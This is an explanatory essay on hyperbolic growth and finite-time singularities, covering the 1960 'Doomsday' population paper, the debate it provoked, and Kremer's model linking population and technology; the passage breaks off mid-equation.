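# Can a Singularity Be Predicted from Hyperbolic Growth? The Limits of Mathematical Models of the Future

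## Hyperbolic growth and why it reaches infinity at a finite date

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to size. When a population growing this way doubles, its yearly percentage increase doubles too, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time, and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. Mathematicians call this point a finite-time singularity.

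The idea became famous in 1960, when *Doomsday*, by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed with population growth slowing. Other researchers have since applied the same method to the world economy and to progress in artificial intelligence. How credible their dates are depends partly on some short algebra.

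### Exponential growth

Write N for the size of a population, t for the time in years, and dN/dt for the speed at which N changes, in people per year. Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate r:

dN/dt = rN

A population twice as large adds twice as many people a year, but the growth rate per person, r, stays the same. The population after t years is N = N₀e^(rt), where N₀ is the starting size and e is about 2.718. It doubles every 0.693/r years. At 2 percent a year (r = 0.02), that is about 35 years, whether the population is a thousand or a billion. *News just in* (Hart, 2026) gives the standard example of bacteria with unlimited food. One bacterium becomes two, then four, then eight, and each doubling takes the same few hours.

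An exponential curve eventually passes any given number, but its value is finite at every date. After a thousand years of continuously compounded growth at 2 percent a year, a population is about 485 million times its starting size.

### Hyperbolic growth

Suppose now that the percentage rate itself rises with N, perhaps because larger populations produce more inventions. The simplest equation of this kind is

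dN/dt = N²/C

where C is a constant in person-years. Dividing both sides by N gives the growth rate per head, N/C, which doubles whenever N doubles.

The equation is easiest to solve for 1/N. By the chain rule of calculus, 1/N changes at the speed −(1/N²) × dN/dt. Putting N²/C in place of dN/dt makes the two N² terms cancel:

d(1/N)/dt = −1/C

The right-hand side is a constant, so 1/N falls by the same amount every year. A positive number that keeps falling by a fixed amount must hit zero, on a date that anyone can calculate. Call that date t_s, the singular date. At any earlier time t,

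1/N = (t_s − t)/C

and turning both sides upside down gives

N = C/(t_s − t)

As t approaches t_s the denominator shrinks to nothing and N passes every limit.

The same formula gives the doubling times. With T years left, the population is C/T. It reaches twice that size, 2C/T, when T/2 years are left, so the doubling takes half the remaining time. The next doubling takes T/4, the one after that T/8, and the infinite sum T/2 + T/4 + T/8 + … equals T.

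Take C = 180 billion person-years and t_s = 2027, which are round versions of the values in the 1960 paper:

| Date | Years left | Population (billions) | Growth rate per year | Next doubling takes | 1/N (N in billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 100 | 1.8 | 1% | 50 years | 0.556 |
| 1977 | 50 | 3.6 | 2% | 25 years | 0.278 |
| 2002 | 25 | 7.2 | 4% | 12.5 years | 0.139 |
| mid-2014 | 12.5 | 14.4 | 8% | 6.25 years | 0.069 |
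| late 2020 | 6.25 | 28.8 | 16% | 3.1 years | 0.035 |
| late 2023 | 3.1 | 57.6 | 32% | 1.6 years | 0.017 |
| start of 2027 | 0 | infinite | infinite | – | 0 |

The first rows are close to the historical record. By Hart's dates, the world had 1 billion people in 1805, 2 billion in 1926 and 4 billion in 1974, so the first doubling took 121 years and the second took 48. The later rows soon become absurd. One day before the singular date, the formula gives about 66 trillion people, or roughly two square metres of land per person. After that date it gives a negative population, as Yakovenko notes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025). The solution is valid only before the singular date, so it can't be used to predict anything about 2028.

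Under dN/dt = N²/C, the time left before the singularity is always C/N, so its date depends on the starting population and must be estimated from data. With the same C but 2.0 billion people in 1927 instead of 1.8 billion, the time left would have been 90 years, and the singularity would have fallen in 2017. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, use the mathematical term for this, a "movable" singularity.

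### The inverse plot

One way to look for hyperbolic growth by eye is to use an inverse plot, a graph of 1/N against time. In the last column of the table, 1/N falls by 0.278 in the fifty years after 1927 and by 0.139 in the next twenty-five, a rate of 1/180, or about 0.0056, a year in both periods. The points therefore lie on a straight line that starts at 0.556 in 1927 and reaches zero in 2027.

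Exponential growth appears on such a graph as a curve that flattens towards the axis but never touches it, because 1/N halves in every doubling time. If hyperbolic growth slows down, the later points lie above the straight line. Yakovenko notes that physicists commonly plot the inverse of a quantity that goes to infinity, for example when they study a material's electrical response near a change of phase.

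The plot's drawback is that it squeezes enormous differences in N into a small space near the axis. Everything from 14.4 billion people to infinity takes up only the last eighth of the line's height, and a straight line through the points can be extended across that space as easily as across any other.

### Related curves, with and without an infinity

Von Foerster and his co-authors worked with a more general equation, in which the growth rate per head rises as some power of N:

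dN/dt = aN^(1+1/k)

Its solution is

N = K/(t_s − t)^k

where a and k are positive constants and K depends on both. Setting k = 1 gives back the simple hyperbola. For other values von Foerster and colleagues showed that a doubling still takes a fixed fraction of the time left, namely 1 − 2^(−1/k). That is half for k = 1, about 29 percent for k = 2 and 75 percent for k = ½.

Growth reaches infinity at a finite date for every positive k, even when the exponent 1 + 1/k is only slightly above one, but the date depends heavily on the exponent. A population now growing at 2 percent a year would reach infinity in 50 years if the exponent is 2, and in 5,000 years if it is 1.01. Johansen and Sornette call the singularity the "generic consequence" of a growth rate that increases as a power of size. They also give an equation whose solution stays finite at the critical date while its growth rate becomes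 infinite, so a singularity need not mean an infinite quantity.

Acceleration alone does not guarantee a singularity. Superexponential growth is any growth whose percentage rate rises over time, and hyperbolic growth is only one kind. A university lecture, *modeling hyperexponential growth* (2018), presents the hyperbola alongside a curve of the form N = N₀exp(αe^(βt)), where α and β are positive constants, whose percentage growth rate rises exponentially. This curve eventually outgrows every ordinary exponential but is finite at every date. The lecture presents both curves as fitting world population since 1700. A hyperbola's close fit to accelerating data is therefore weak evidence of a coming singularity, because a curve that stays finite may fit about as well.

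The usual model of growth that levels off is the logistic curve, dN/dt = rN(1 − N/M), where N is the population and M is the largest population the environment can support. Growth is nearly exponential while N is small and slows almost to a stop as N nears M, so the curve looks like a flattened S.

The logistic equation, when multiplied out, is an exponential growth term minus a term in N². Yakovenko changes the minus to a plus, which gives dN/dt = N/T + N²/C, where T is a constant in years. A small population then grows almost exponentially and a large one almost hyperbolically, so the population again reaches infinity at a finite date. The sign of the N² term therefore determines whether the population levels off or reaches infinity. Because that term has little effect while N is small, early data may not show which sign is correct.

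### Two meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function or equation stops behaving normally, for instance by becoming infinite. The "technological singularity", a historically related idea, is a supposed runaway increase in machine intelligence, after which people could no longer follow or predict events.

The use of "singularity" for a turning point in history goes back to mathematicians. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of a fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human life as people knew it could not go on. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. The point where a hyperbola reaches infinity is a pole,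 a much simpler kind of singularity. Ulam gave no equation or date, and probably meant the phrase as a figure of speech.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vinge used the word "singularity" for the creation of intelligence greater than human, because this would be a point where "our models must be discarded". A mathematical formula similarly gives no usable value at its singularity. The analogy does not extend to infinite growth, because Vinge described "an exponential runaway", and an exponential curve never becomes infinite at a finite date. Vinge expected the event between 2005 and 2030, based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware and not on a fitted hyperbola.

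Current usage is even looser. Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, claimed in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In October Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, another AI company, published a speech to a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in *Import AI 477* and wrote that the world was in the singularity's "early stages". Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that Silicon Valley's leaders mean a turning point at which AI drives change faster than people can keep up. Clark's phrase fits a period of rapid change but not a single point on a time axis. Whether Altman and Clark are right has no bearing on whether any curve goes to infinity. From here on, "singularity" without an adjective has its mathematical meaning.

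### Projections, forecasts and two kinds of error

A projection is a calculation of what follows from stated assumptions, while a forecast is a claim about what will happen. If a driver has 120 kilometres to go and keeps to 60 kilometres an hour, the trip will take two hours. This projection remains correct even if the driver then meets a traffic jam, but a forecast such as "I'll be there by six" could turn out to be false because of the jam.

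People easily mistake a projection for a forecast, because a projection often comes with a date or a number attached. Experts who projected the population of the United States in the 1930s assumed that fertility would stay low, so they expected slow growth and rapid ageing, according to The Society Pages, a sociology website. Fertility did not stay low, and a reader who had taken the projections as forecasts would have been badly misled, even if the arithmetic was sound. The 1960 paper is open to the same mistake, because its title gives a specific day, while its subtitle adds the condition that population "grows as it has grown in the last two millenia".

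A forecast made from an equation can be wrong because the equation's constants are uncertain (parameter error) or because the equation itself is wrong or stops applying (structural error). Suppose a ten-year-old child is 140 centimetres tall and grows about 6 centimetres a year. Extending that rate to age forty predicts a height of 3.2 metres. If careless measurement put the yearly figure off by up to half a centimetre either way, allowing for this parameter error widens the prediction to between 3.05 and 3.35 metres. The true height will be far below that range because children stop growing. Measuring the child more carefully would not reduce this structural error.

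A margin of error calculated from the fit of a curve normally covers only error in the parameters. Von Foerster and colleagues gave their singular date a margin of plus or minus 5.5 years. That margin describes how precisely their data determined the equation's constants, assuming the equation would hold until that date. It does not allow for a change in how many children people have. The 2018 lecture's reasons why a model does not settle the future include that nobody knows all the variables and that people adapt and change the rules.

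A hyperbolic equation for population must stop holding before its singular date, because a finite planet cannot hold an infinite number of people. We cannot work out from the equation itself when or how it will fail. This leaves open what, if anything, we can learn about the future from a fitted singular date.

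## The 1960 forecast of infinite population

*Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" on 4 November 1960. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, who wrote it, came from outside demography. All three worked in the department of electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, and von Foerster was a physicist and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. The five-page paper goes from a hypothesis about human cooperation to a fitted curve, a doomsday date and a proposal to halve the birth rate.

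### The hypothesis

Von Foerster and colleagues start with an imaginary population that has unlimited food and no predators. Births and deaths per head are constant, so the difference between them, which they call "productivity", is constant too, and the population grows exponentially.

Biologists usually assume that productivity falls as a population grows, because its members compete for food and predators find a dense population easier to hunt. The simplest version of that assumption produces the logistic curve, and the authors accept that it fits the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in laboratory dishes fairly well.

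They doubt that it fits people, because people communicate. Their reasoning comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each player's result depends on what the others do. Animals that communicate poorly play something close to a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player wins the others lose. People can form coalitions, and if the coalitions keep merging, humanity ends up as a single player whose only opponent is nature. A bigger coalition is more versatile, so more people may mean fewer hazards and better living conditions. Productivity would then rise with numbers:

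growth rate per head = aN^(1/k)

Multiplying both sides by N gives the general equation of the previous section, whose solution reaches infinity at a finite date for every positive k. The authors had therefore assumed a singularity before they looked at any population figures, and they used the figures to estimate its date.

They offer little evidence for the hypothesis itself. They mention the gradual development of social organisation, the growth of cities and the spread of mass communication, but none of these enters the calculation. Any other cause that made growth per head rise with population in the same way would produce the same curve. They also expected productivity to be only a "weak function" of N, but the fit put k close to 1, which means that productivity roughly doubles whenever the population doubles. A weak effect would require a much larger k. With k = 10, doubling the population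 would raise productivity by only 7 percent.

### The data and the fit

The authors searched the literature and kept 24 estimates of world population, dating from the time of Christ to 1958, though they say in a note that they left 1958 out of the calculations. They cite the *Encyclopedia Americana* and the *World Almanac*. They chose world totals because migration and local fluctuations matter less at that scale. To avoid counting any figure twice, they dropped estimates that seemed to be copied from one another.

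They then found the three constants in N = K/(t_s − t)^k by least squares, which means choosing the values that minimize the sum of the squared differences between each population estimate and the formula's result for the same date.

| Constant | What it does | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| t_s | singular date | 2026.87 ± 5.50 years |
| K | sets the size of the population | (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹ |
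| k | sets how sharply the curve bends | 0.990 ± 0.009 |

The formula's root mean square deviation from the estimates, a kind of average gap, was about 7 percent. With k so near 1, the curve is almost a simple hyperbola. It gives about 95 million people for the year 1, 2.8 billion for the start of 1960 and 26.6 billion for the start of 2020.

The authors miscalculated two constants from these values. They give the doubling time as 0.445 times the years left before the singular date, but their own formula, 1 − 2^(−1/k), gives a factor of 0.503. For the start of 1960, with 66.87 years left, the formula gives a doubling time of 34 years, while the printed factor gives 30. They also give *a* as 5.5 × 10⁻¹², but K and k imply 4.3 × 10⁻¹². Neither error affects the singular date, which was estimated directly in the fit.

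The article's one graph plots population against the years left until the singular date, with logarithmic scales on both axes, so equal distances represent equal ratios. As the authors point out, a hyperbola appears as a straight line on such a graph only if the chosen singular date is right. The scales also change how long the extrapolation looks. The 65 years from 1960 until one year before the singular date take up almost twice as much of the axis as the eighteen centuries from Christ to 1800.

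The authors measure the distance from their last observation to the singular date by the calendar. They write that they need to go only 4 percent beyond that observation, and that even Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years. Measured in people, the step is much larger. On the fitted curve, the population doubled about five times between the year 1 and 1960, and it would have to double infinitely many times between 1960 and the singular date.

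### How the date became a Friday

Read strictly, 2026.87 is 14 November 2026, but the authors rounded to two decimals, so the figure covers every day from 12 to 16 November. The margin of 5.5 years either way extends the range to May 2021 through May 2032, about 4,000 days.

Von Foerster looked near the centre of the span for "an appropriate date" and found a Friday the 13th, according to a 1960 New York Times explanation quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), which reposts a news story from *Science*. The span contains eighteen such Fridays, and only the one in November 2026 is also von Foerster's birthday. "It was a joke," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Cohen added that the science does not support the date "at all", and pointed to the margin of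 error in the 1960 article's equation.

### Running the curve backwards

The authors also extended the curve into the past, which they recommended as a source of "some fun". It gives a population of about 200,000 a million years ago. They placed a population of one, a hypothetical Adam, about 200 billion years ago, though the fitted constants give 233 billion. Either figure is far greater than the age of the universe, which they took to be 24 billion years and which is now estimated at about 13.8 billion.

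This absurd age comes from the same rule that produces the infinite population. If growth per head is proportional to population size, a very small population hardly grows at all, and a population of one takes about 117 billion years to double. The authors explained the failure by noting that the idea of communication loses some of its meaning so far back. They thereby accepted that the equation applies only within a limited range.

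They set no such limit on the years ahead. For those years they relied on the principle of "adequate technology". They argued that people had always found ways to feed themselves, through several technological revolutions, and that the population figures had stayed close to the curve throughout. They concluded "with considerable confidence" that a principle that had held for more than 100 generations would hold for at least three more. Their great-great-grandchildren would therefore not starve but "be squeezed to death". The historian MacEachern, drawing on von Foerster's papers, reports in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026) that the authors had first planned to write "choke".

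### The "peoplo-stat"

At the end of the article, the authors argued that people need not wait for famine to stop the growth, since they now shape their own surroundings more than nature does. They could instead build a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady much as a thermostat holds a temperature. The authors thought finding a way to maintain a chosen level mattered more than which level was chosen.

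Population growth stops when the birth rate equals the death rate, which the model treats as one divided by the average life span. If people live 50 years on average, that allows 20 births a year per thousand people. The 1960 paper estimated that stopping growth would require cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time, or the average family to just above two children. It warned that this would become harder because the gap between births and deaths was widening.

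They said much less about the means. They listed existing proposals, such as legislation, heavy taxes on families with more than two children and the loss of tax deductions, and answered the idea of emigration into space with a joke about re-entry permits. MacEachern calls the article "opaque" on whether they had birth control or coercion in mind. Time magazine, however, which noted that von Foerster had three children, presented heavy taxation as his preferred method.

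In November 1960 a woman from Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who had read in Time about the article, wrote to von Foerster. She was middle-aged, had two teenage daughters and was pregnant again. She said women would soon bring the numbers down if the law and their doctors let them choose how many children to have. Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly and promised to use what influence he had. His reply is evidence against reading the peoplo-stat as a plan for compulsion, though a private letter can't establish what all three authors meant in print.

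The birth rate has since fallen by roughly as much as the authors wanted. It is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to bdnews24.com's *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026), a summary of an article in The Independent. Population is still growing, partly because people live longer. By the authors' rule, if people live 70 years on average, population stays constant only at about 14 births per thousand people a year.

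### The dispute in *Science*

The first replies appeared in *Science* in March 1961. James Robertson, Victor Bond and Eugene Cronkite wrote one, W. E. Howland another and Marvin Shinbrot a third, and the authors answered them in the same issue. In June the Princeton demographer Ansley Coale published a letter on population density and growth, and the authors wrote a six-page reply. Harold Dorn, of the National Institutes of Health, attacked the forecast in an article early in 1962, and the authors responded that April.

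Critics called the work "ridiculous", bdnews24.com reports, but the authors stood by their calculations. MacEachern writes that *Science* sent von Foerster a letter it planned to print, and that he mistook it for criticism and wrote a withering rebuttal. He learned at the last moment that the letter was a joke and had to rewrite his reply in a hurry.

One objection from demographers was that the doubling time can't fall below the nine months of a pregnancy. This is correct and rules out an infinite population, but the fitted curve reaches a nine-month doubling time only in about May 2025. A stricter limit assumes that a quarter of all people are women of childbearing age, that each of them has a baby every year, and that nobody dies. The population would then grow by about 25 percent a year, a rate the curve exceeds only from late 2022. Real growth fell behind the curve around 1993, when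 the curve's growth rate was about 2.9 percent a year, which human biology easily allows. The objection showed that the equation had to fail before its singular date, but it gave no reason to expect a failure as early as 1993.

In *Future Of The Human Race*, a newspaper article of October 1961, the New Zealand physicist Keay raised a related problem. The equation allows newborn babies to add to growth at once, although people take fifteen to twenty years to start having children. Keay thought that accounting for this delay would slightly postpone the singular date, but this small, realistic change to the equation can remove the infinity altogether. If this year's births depend only on how many people were alive fifteen years ago, a finite population at that time can produce only finitely many births. The population therefore stays finite at every date, though it may still grow extremely fast.

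The two camps also disagreed about method. Demographers usually work out births and deaths separately for each age group and add up the results. Von Foerster and colleagues deliberately did not, arguing that averages over all ages and several generations would do for a general account of long periods. A demographer who sees that women are having fewer children knows that there will be fewer mothers in twenty years, but a curve fitted to population totals doesn't reflect this decline until the totals themselves change. The detailed method, however, is only as good as its assumptions about future births and deaths. According to bdnews24.com, the 1960 equation did better than most demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s.

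Dorn predicted in the 1962 article that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", as quoted in Slashdot's repost. The forecast did prove unreliable, but this took longer to show than Dorn expected, because the curve stayed close to the actual figures for about three decades.

Von Foerster and colleagues replied on 13 April 1962 with "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", which Umpleby lists among the documents of the debate in *Papers on World Population*. The distinction mattered to both camps. Demographers in official agencies commonly called their own figures projections, which left readers responsible for using them as forecasts. Von Foerster and colleagues could point to the "if" in their subtitle. As a projection, their result is sound, and no later fall in births can refute it.

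The subtitle of the original article contains an "if", but the text also makes claims about what will happen. It states that "we can predict doomsday within approximately ten years" and that adequate technology can be expected to last for three more generations. Dorn was entitled to judge both claims as forecasts.

The critics rejected the curve and how its authors used it, but both camps thought population growth could cause harm. Coale and Dorn both sat on the Panel on Population Problems, whose report the National Academy of Sciences (1963) published to stimulate "thought and action". Dorn's *World Population Growth* (1964), a reprint of the 1962 article, has the subtitle "an international dilemma".

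### The press in 1960 and in 2026

The New York Times reported the article on the day it came out, writing that a physicist had put "a definite date on Doomsday" and explaining how von Foerster had picked the Friday. Time was less careful with the mathematics and called 13 November 2026 the "most likely date", although nothing in the fit favours that day over the days around it. It did report that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population and was using the equation to get attention. How far the authors meant the article as a warning is a separate question, and it matters for judging how an infinity in a model can be useful.

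Walt Kelly drew three *Pogo* comic strips about the article. Von Foerster enjoyed the attention, but told the editor of *Science* that he sometimes felt he was the one being "squeezed to death", by the number of responses. Keay's article, which brought the argument to readers far from Illinois, converted the curve into acres of land per person, from 338 at the time of Christ to about 12 in 1961 and zero in 2026. Keay called the zero "absurd" but still took the curve's close fit to past figures as proof that it was correct, and warned that the forecast "cannot be ignored". According to bdnews24.com, the equation later appeared in textbooks, before a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 and in an abortion case at the US Supreme Court in 1971.

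As the date approached, the story returned, usually told as a joke. Newkey-Burden (2026) opened *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* by asking whether readers had heard that the world was ending that week. Newkey-Burden also repeated the claim in *Science*'s news story that the data began in about 400 BC, although von Foerster's paper gives the time of Christ. In *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, Shendruk (2026) told readers not to cancel their plans and explained that on von Foerster's curve the population would have been doubling every six months by the end of 2025.

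DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, reports that the world had about 8.3 billion people in the autumn of 2026 and that many governments were worrying about too few births. DeGeurin calls the 1960 estimate "dead wrong". The fact that nothing happened on November 13 is poor evidence for that verdict, because the forecast's margin of error runs until May 2032. The size of the population is much better evidence. Even if the predicted date of infinite population is moved to the end of that margin, the fitted formula gives about 30 billion people or more for November 2026.

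*Science* marked the anniversary with an essay by the economist Javier Birchenall, who called the equation's failure a lesson in "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". Cohen said the equation failed because von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is true of the equation, which has no term for such a choice, but the article's last page includes an appeal for people to have fewer children.

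## The feedback between people and technology

Von Foerster and colleagues attributed rising growth to people's ability to form ever larger coalitions, but did not explain how a coalition produces more food or fewer deaths. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Kremer (1993) proposed a more specific cause. More people have more ideas, better ideas allow the same land to feed more people, and population grows until it again reaches the number the land can feed. The next round of invention then goes faster because there are more inventors.

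### Deriving the hyperbola

Let Y be the world's yearly output, A the level of technology and N, as before, the population. Kremer assumes that, on a fixed amount of land,

Y = AN^α

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Because α is below 1, doubling the number of people less than doubles output. Output per person, A/N^(1−α), therefore falls as the land becomes crowded and rises as technology improves.

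The assumption about births comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population presses against the food supply. Population grows when output per person is above the level at which births balance deaths, and shrinks when it is below. Kremer simplifies by making this adjustment instantaneous, so output per person always stays at that level, here called y₀:

A/N^(1−α) = y₀

Better technology then leads to more people but no lasting rise in living standards. Ashraf and Galor (2011) tested this in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* using differences in land between countries and found support for it. The equation also implies that population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Kremer takes one-third as a generous value for 1−α, so technology that is 1 percent better supports about 3 percent more people.

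The remaining assumption is about invention. Each person has the same chance of a useful idea, however many other people there are, and an idea costs no more to produce if a million people use it than if ten do. Twice as many people therefore improve everyone's technology twice as fast:

(dA/dt)/A = gN

where g is each person's contribution. Since population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology,

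(dN/dt)/N = gN/(1−α)

This is the simple hyperbolic equation dN/dt = N²/C, with C = (1−α)/g. If C is 180 billion person-years and 1−α is one-third, a billion people improve technology by about 0.19 percent a year, which is enough for the population to grow by 0.56 percent.

### The link from output to people

If population stopped growing but people went on inventing, technology would improve at the constant rate gN, which is exponential growth. People would become steadily richer, but nothing would reach infinity. Growth keeps accelerating only while extra output turns into extra people, or into something else that can invent, as in forecasts in which AI replaces human researchers.

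The extra people also have to arrive fast enough to sustain hyperbolic growth. *Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth* (Golosovsky, 2010) reviews models in which population, N, grows towards M, the largest number the Earth can support, at a rate of at most r, while inventors raise M at a rate γN, where γ is a small constant. As long as γN is far below r, population stays close to M and follows a hyperbola. Once γN is far above r, population can't keep up with M and grows exponentially. M's percentage growth rate then rises only exponentially, so the model no longer reaches infinity at a finite date, even if everyone goes on having as many children as the food supply allows.

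Kremer also develops a fuller version in which population takes time to respond, so output per person rises slowly as invention speeds up. Based on studies of fertility, Kremer assumes that population growth rises with income in poor societies and falls with it in rich ones, so population growth eventually slows in this version.

### Lee's and Korotayev's models

Kremer's model resembles one that the demographer Ronald Lee published in 1988, in which technology and population also raise each other. But Lee followed the economist Ester Boserup in attributing invention to need, with crowded people adopting new methods because the old ones no longer feed them. Kremer objects that if need drove invention, rising incomes should have slowed it, but incomes and invention rose together over most of history. Lee intended his model only for a stage in which technology can still overcome shortages of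 natural resources. If it no longer can, the feedback weakens regardless of the number of inventors.

Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, replace technology, which nobody can measure directly over two thousand years, with surplus. This is output per person above subsistence, which they put at $440 a year in 1990 prices. With S for surplus and a and b as constants, their equations are

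dN/dt = aSN

dS/dt = bNS

In the model, a larger surplus per person (S) makes the population (N) grow faster, and a larger population makes S grow faster. S rises by a fixed amount for each added person, so once both are large, S is nearly proportional to N and population again grows hyperbolically. Total surplus, S times N, then grows roughly as the square of a hyperbola, which would explain why output accelerates more sharply than population.

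Korotayev and Malkov ran the equations forward from the year 1 and closely matched estimates of world population and output up to 1973. However, the starting surplus is very sensitive to the income estimate. They put income in the year 1 at about $444 per person, which leaves a surplus of about $4, so an income estimate 1 percent higher would roughly double the surplus.

Both models treat humanity as a single population, although people in Tasmania or Hawaii could not learn from inventors in China. In *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*, Korotayev replies that most people lived in a connected belt across Eurasia and North Africa. Wheat, cattle, the plough and ironworking spread through this belt, though often over centuries. He also treats the hyperbolic trend as a sign that people were connected, which is circular if the connection is supposed to explain the trend.

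### A million years of growth rates

To test the model, Kremer collected estimates of world population for 37 periods, from a million years ago to the 1980s, and compared the growth rate in each period with the population at its start. Each additional billion people went with about 0.52 percentage points more growth a year, with a standard error of 0.03, whereas the two should be unrelated if technology advanced independently of population. This implies a C of 191 billion person-years, close to the 1960 value, although the two studies cover much of the same history. Population size accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates, or 62 percent when longer periods counted for more.

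The table compares some of Kremer's figures with a growth rate of exactly 0.524 percent per billion people:

| Start of period | Population (millions) | Estimated growth per year | Growth by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.005% | 0.002% |
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.069% | 0.004% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.089% |
| 1300 | 360 | −0.028% | 0.19% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
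| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The rule works fairly well from 1500 to 1960. But after 4000 BC, population grew almost twenty times as fast as the rule allows, perhaps because people were settling new land. This discrepancy hardly affects the statistics, because all the ancient growth rates are close to zero compared with those of the twentieth century.

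The ancient figures are also unreliable. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel concluded that a one-off jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as sustained hyperbolic growth.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay that growth must have sped up at some point. If population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000, whereas Kremer's figures give a factor of about 40. But Christiano accepted that the estimate for the year 1 could be badly wrong. If population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a factor of about 100, which is much more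 plausible. The case for acceleration before 1500 is therefore weak.

### Is population the cause or the effect?

Even with perfect population figures, we could not tell which way the cause runs, because population could follow technology without contributing to it. Kremer shows how this could produce the same curve. Suppose that technology improves at a speed proportional to A⁴, however many people there are. If 1−α is one-third and population still rises to the limit set by technology, population again follows a simple hyperbola.

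Kremer argues that this version fails on modern data. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, so its growth rate should have risen eightfold, but it did not. Kremer admits that technology might have accelerated its own growth this strongly until recently and then stopped, but finds that less plausible than a model in which research requires people.

Garfinkel also questions whether invention drove as much of the growth before modern times as the model assumes. Farmers also raised output by clearing land, accumulating draught animals and spreading existing crops. Part of the growth after 1500, when Kremer's rule begins to fit well, probably came from potatoes and maize brought from the Americas. People in the Old World didn't invent these crops, and the crops' arrival had little to do with how many potential inventors lived there.

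### Regions separated by rising seas

A better test of causation would compare places with different populations and no shared technology. Modern countries are unsuitable because they borrow technology from one another. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which has fewer people than Zaire but can use techniques from all over the world.

Around 10,000 BC, at the end of the last ice age, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world and nearly ended contact between them. Kremer assumes that the separated regions began with similar technology and population density, so the larger ones had more inventors. By 1500, just after Columbus's voyage, the larger regions should have been ahead in technology.

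| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Kremer's calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurasia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set the constant) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | – |

The level of technology followed the order of land area exactly. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles, which mainland Australians had. On Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the population died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated it. If every ranking were equally likely, the chance of this one would be 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions and 1 in 120 with Flinders Island.

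Those odds make the evidence look stronger than it is. Large continents have more inventors than small islands, but they also have more climates and more wild plants and animals to domesticate, and five regions are too few to separate these influences. Tasmania is the most persuasive case, because archaeologists have found that its people once made bone tools and later lost the skill. This suggests that a small population has trouble even keeping what it knows, but Kremer's equation has no term for lost knowledge.

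The calculated densities are much less accurate than the ranking. The calculated density for the Americas is about a sixth of the actual one. To match the density of Eurasia and Africa, Kremer had to assume growth of 3.35 percent a year per billion people, more than six times the estimate from the million-year data. At that rate, the population of Eurasia and Africa, 407 million, would have been growing by 1.4 percent a year in 1500 and would have become infinite around 1573.

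Kremer calls some of the assumptions "heroic" and suggests that the world may have had 10 million people in 10,000 BC instead of 4 million. Using that figure and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region gives a density of about 0.2 people per square kilometre for the Americas. The comparison is reasonable evidence that larger populations help invention, but poor evidence that growth is hyperbolic.

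### Do ideas get harder to find?

In Kremer's simple model, a given number of people improve technology by the same percentage however much has already been invented. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that, in every industry they examined, the same percentage improvement took more researchers over time. Keeping up Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computer chip density, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

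Harder ideas slow the feedback but do not necessarily remove the singularity. Kremer considers a more general equation by Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors:

dA/dt = gNA^φ

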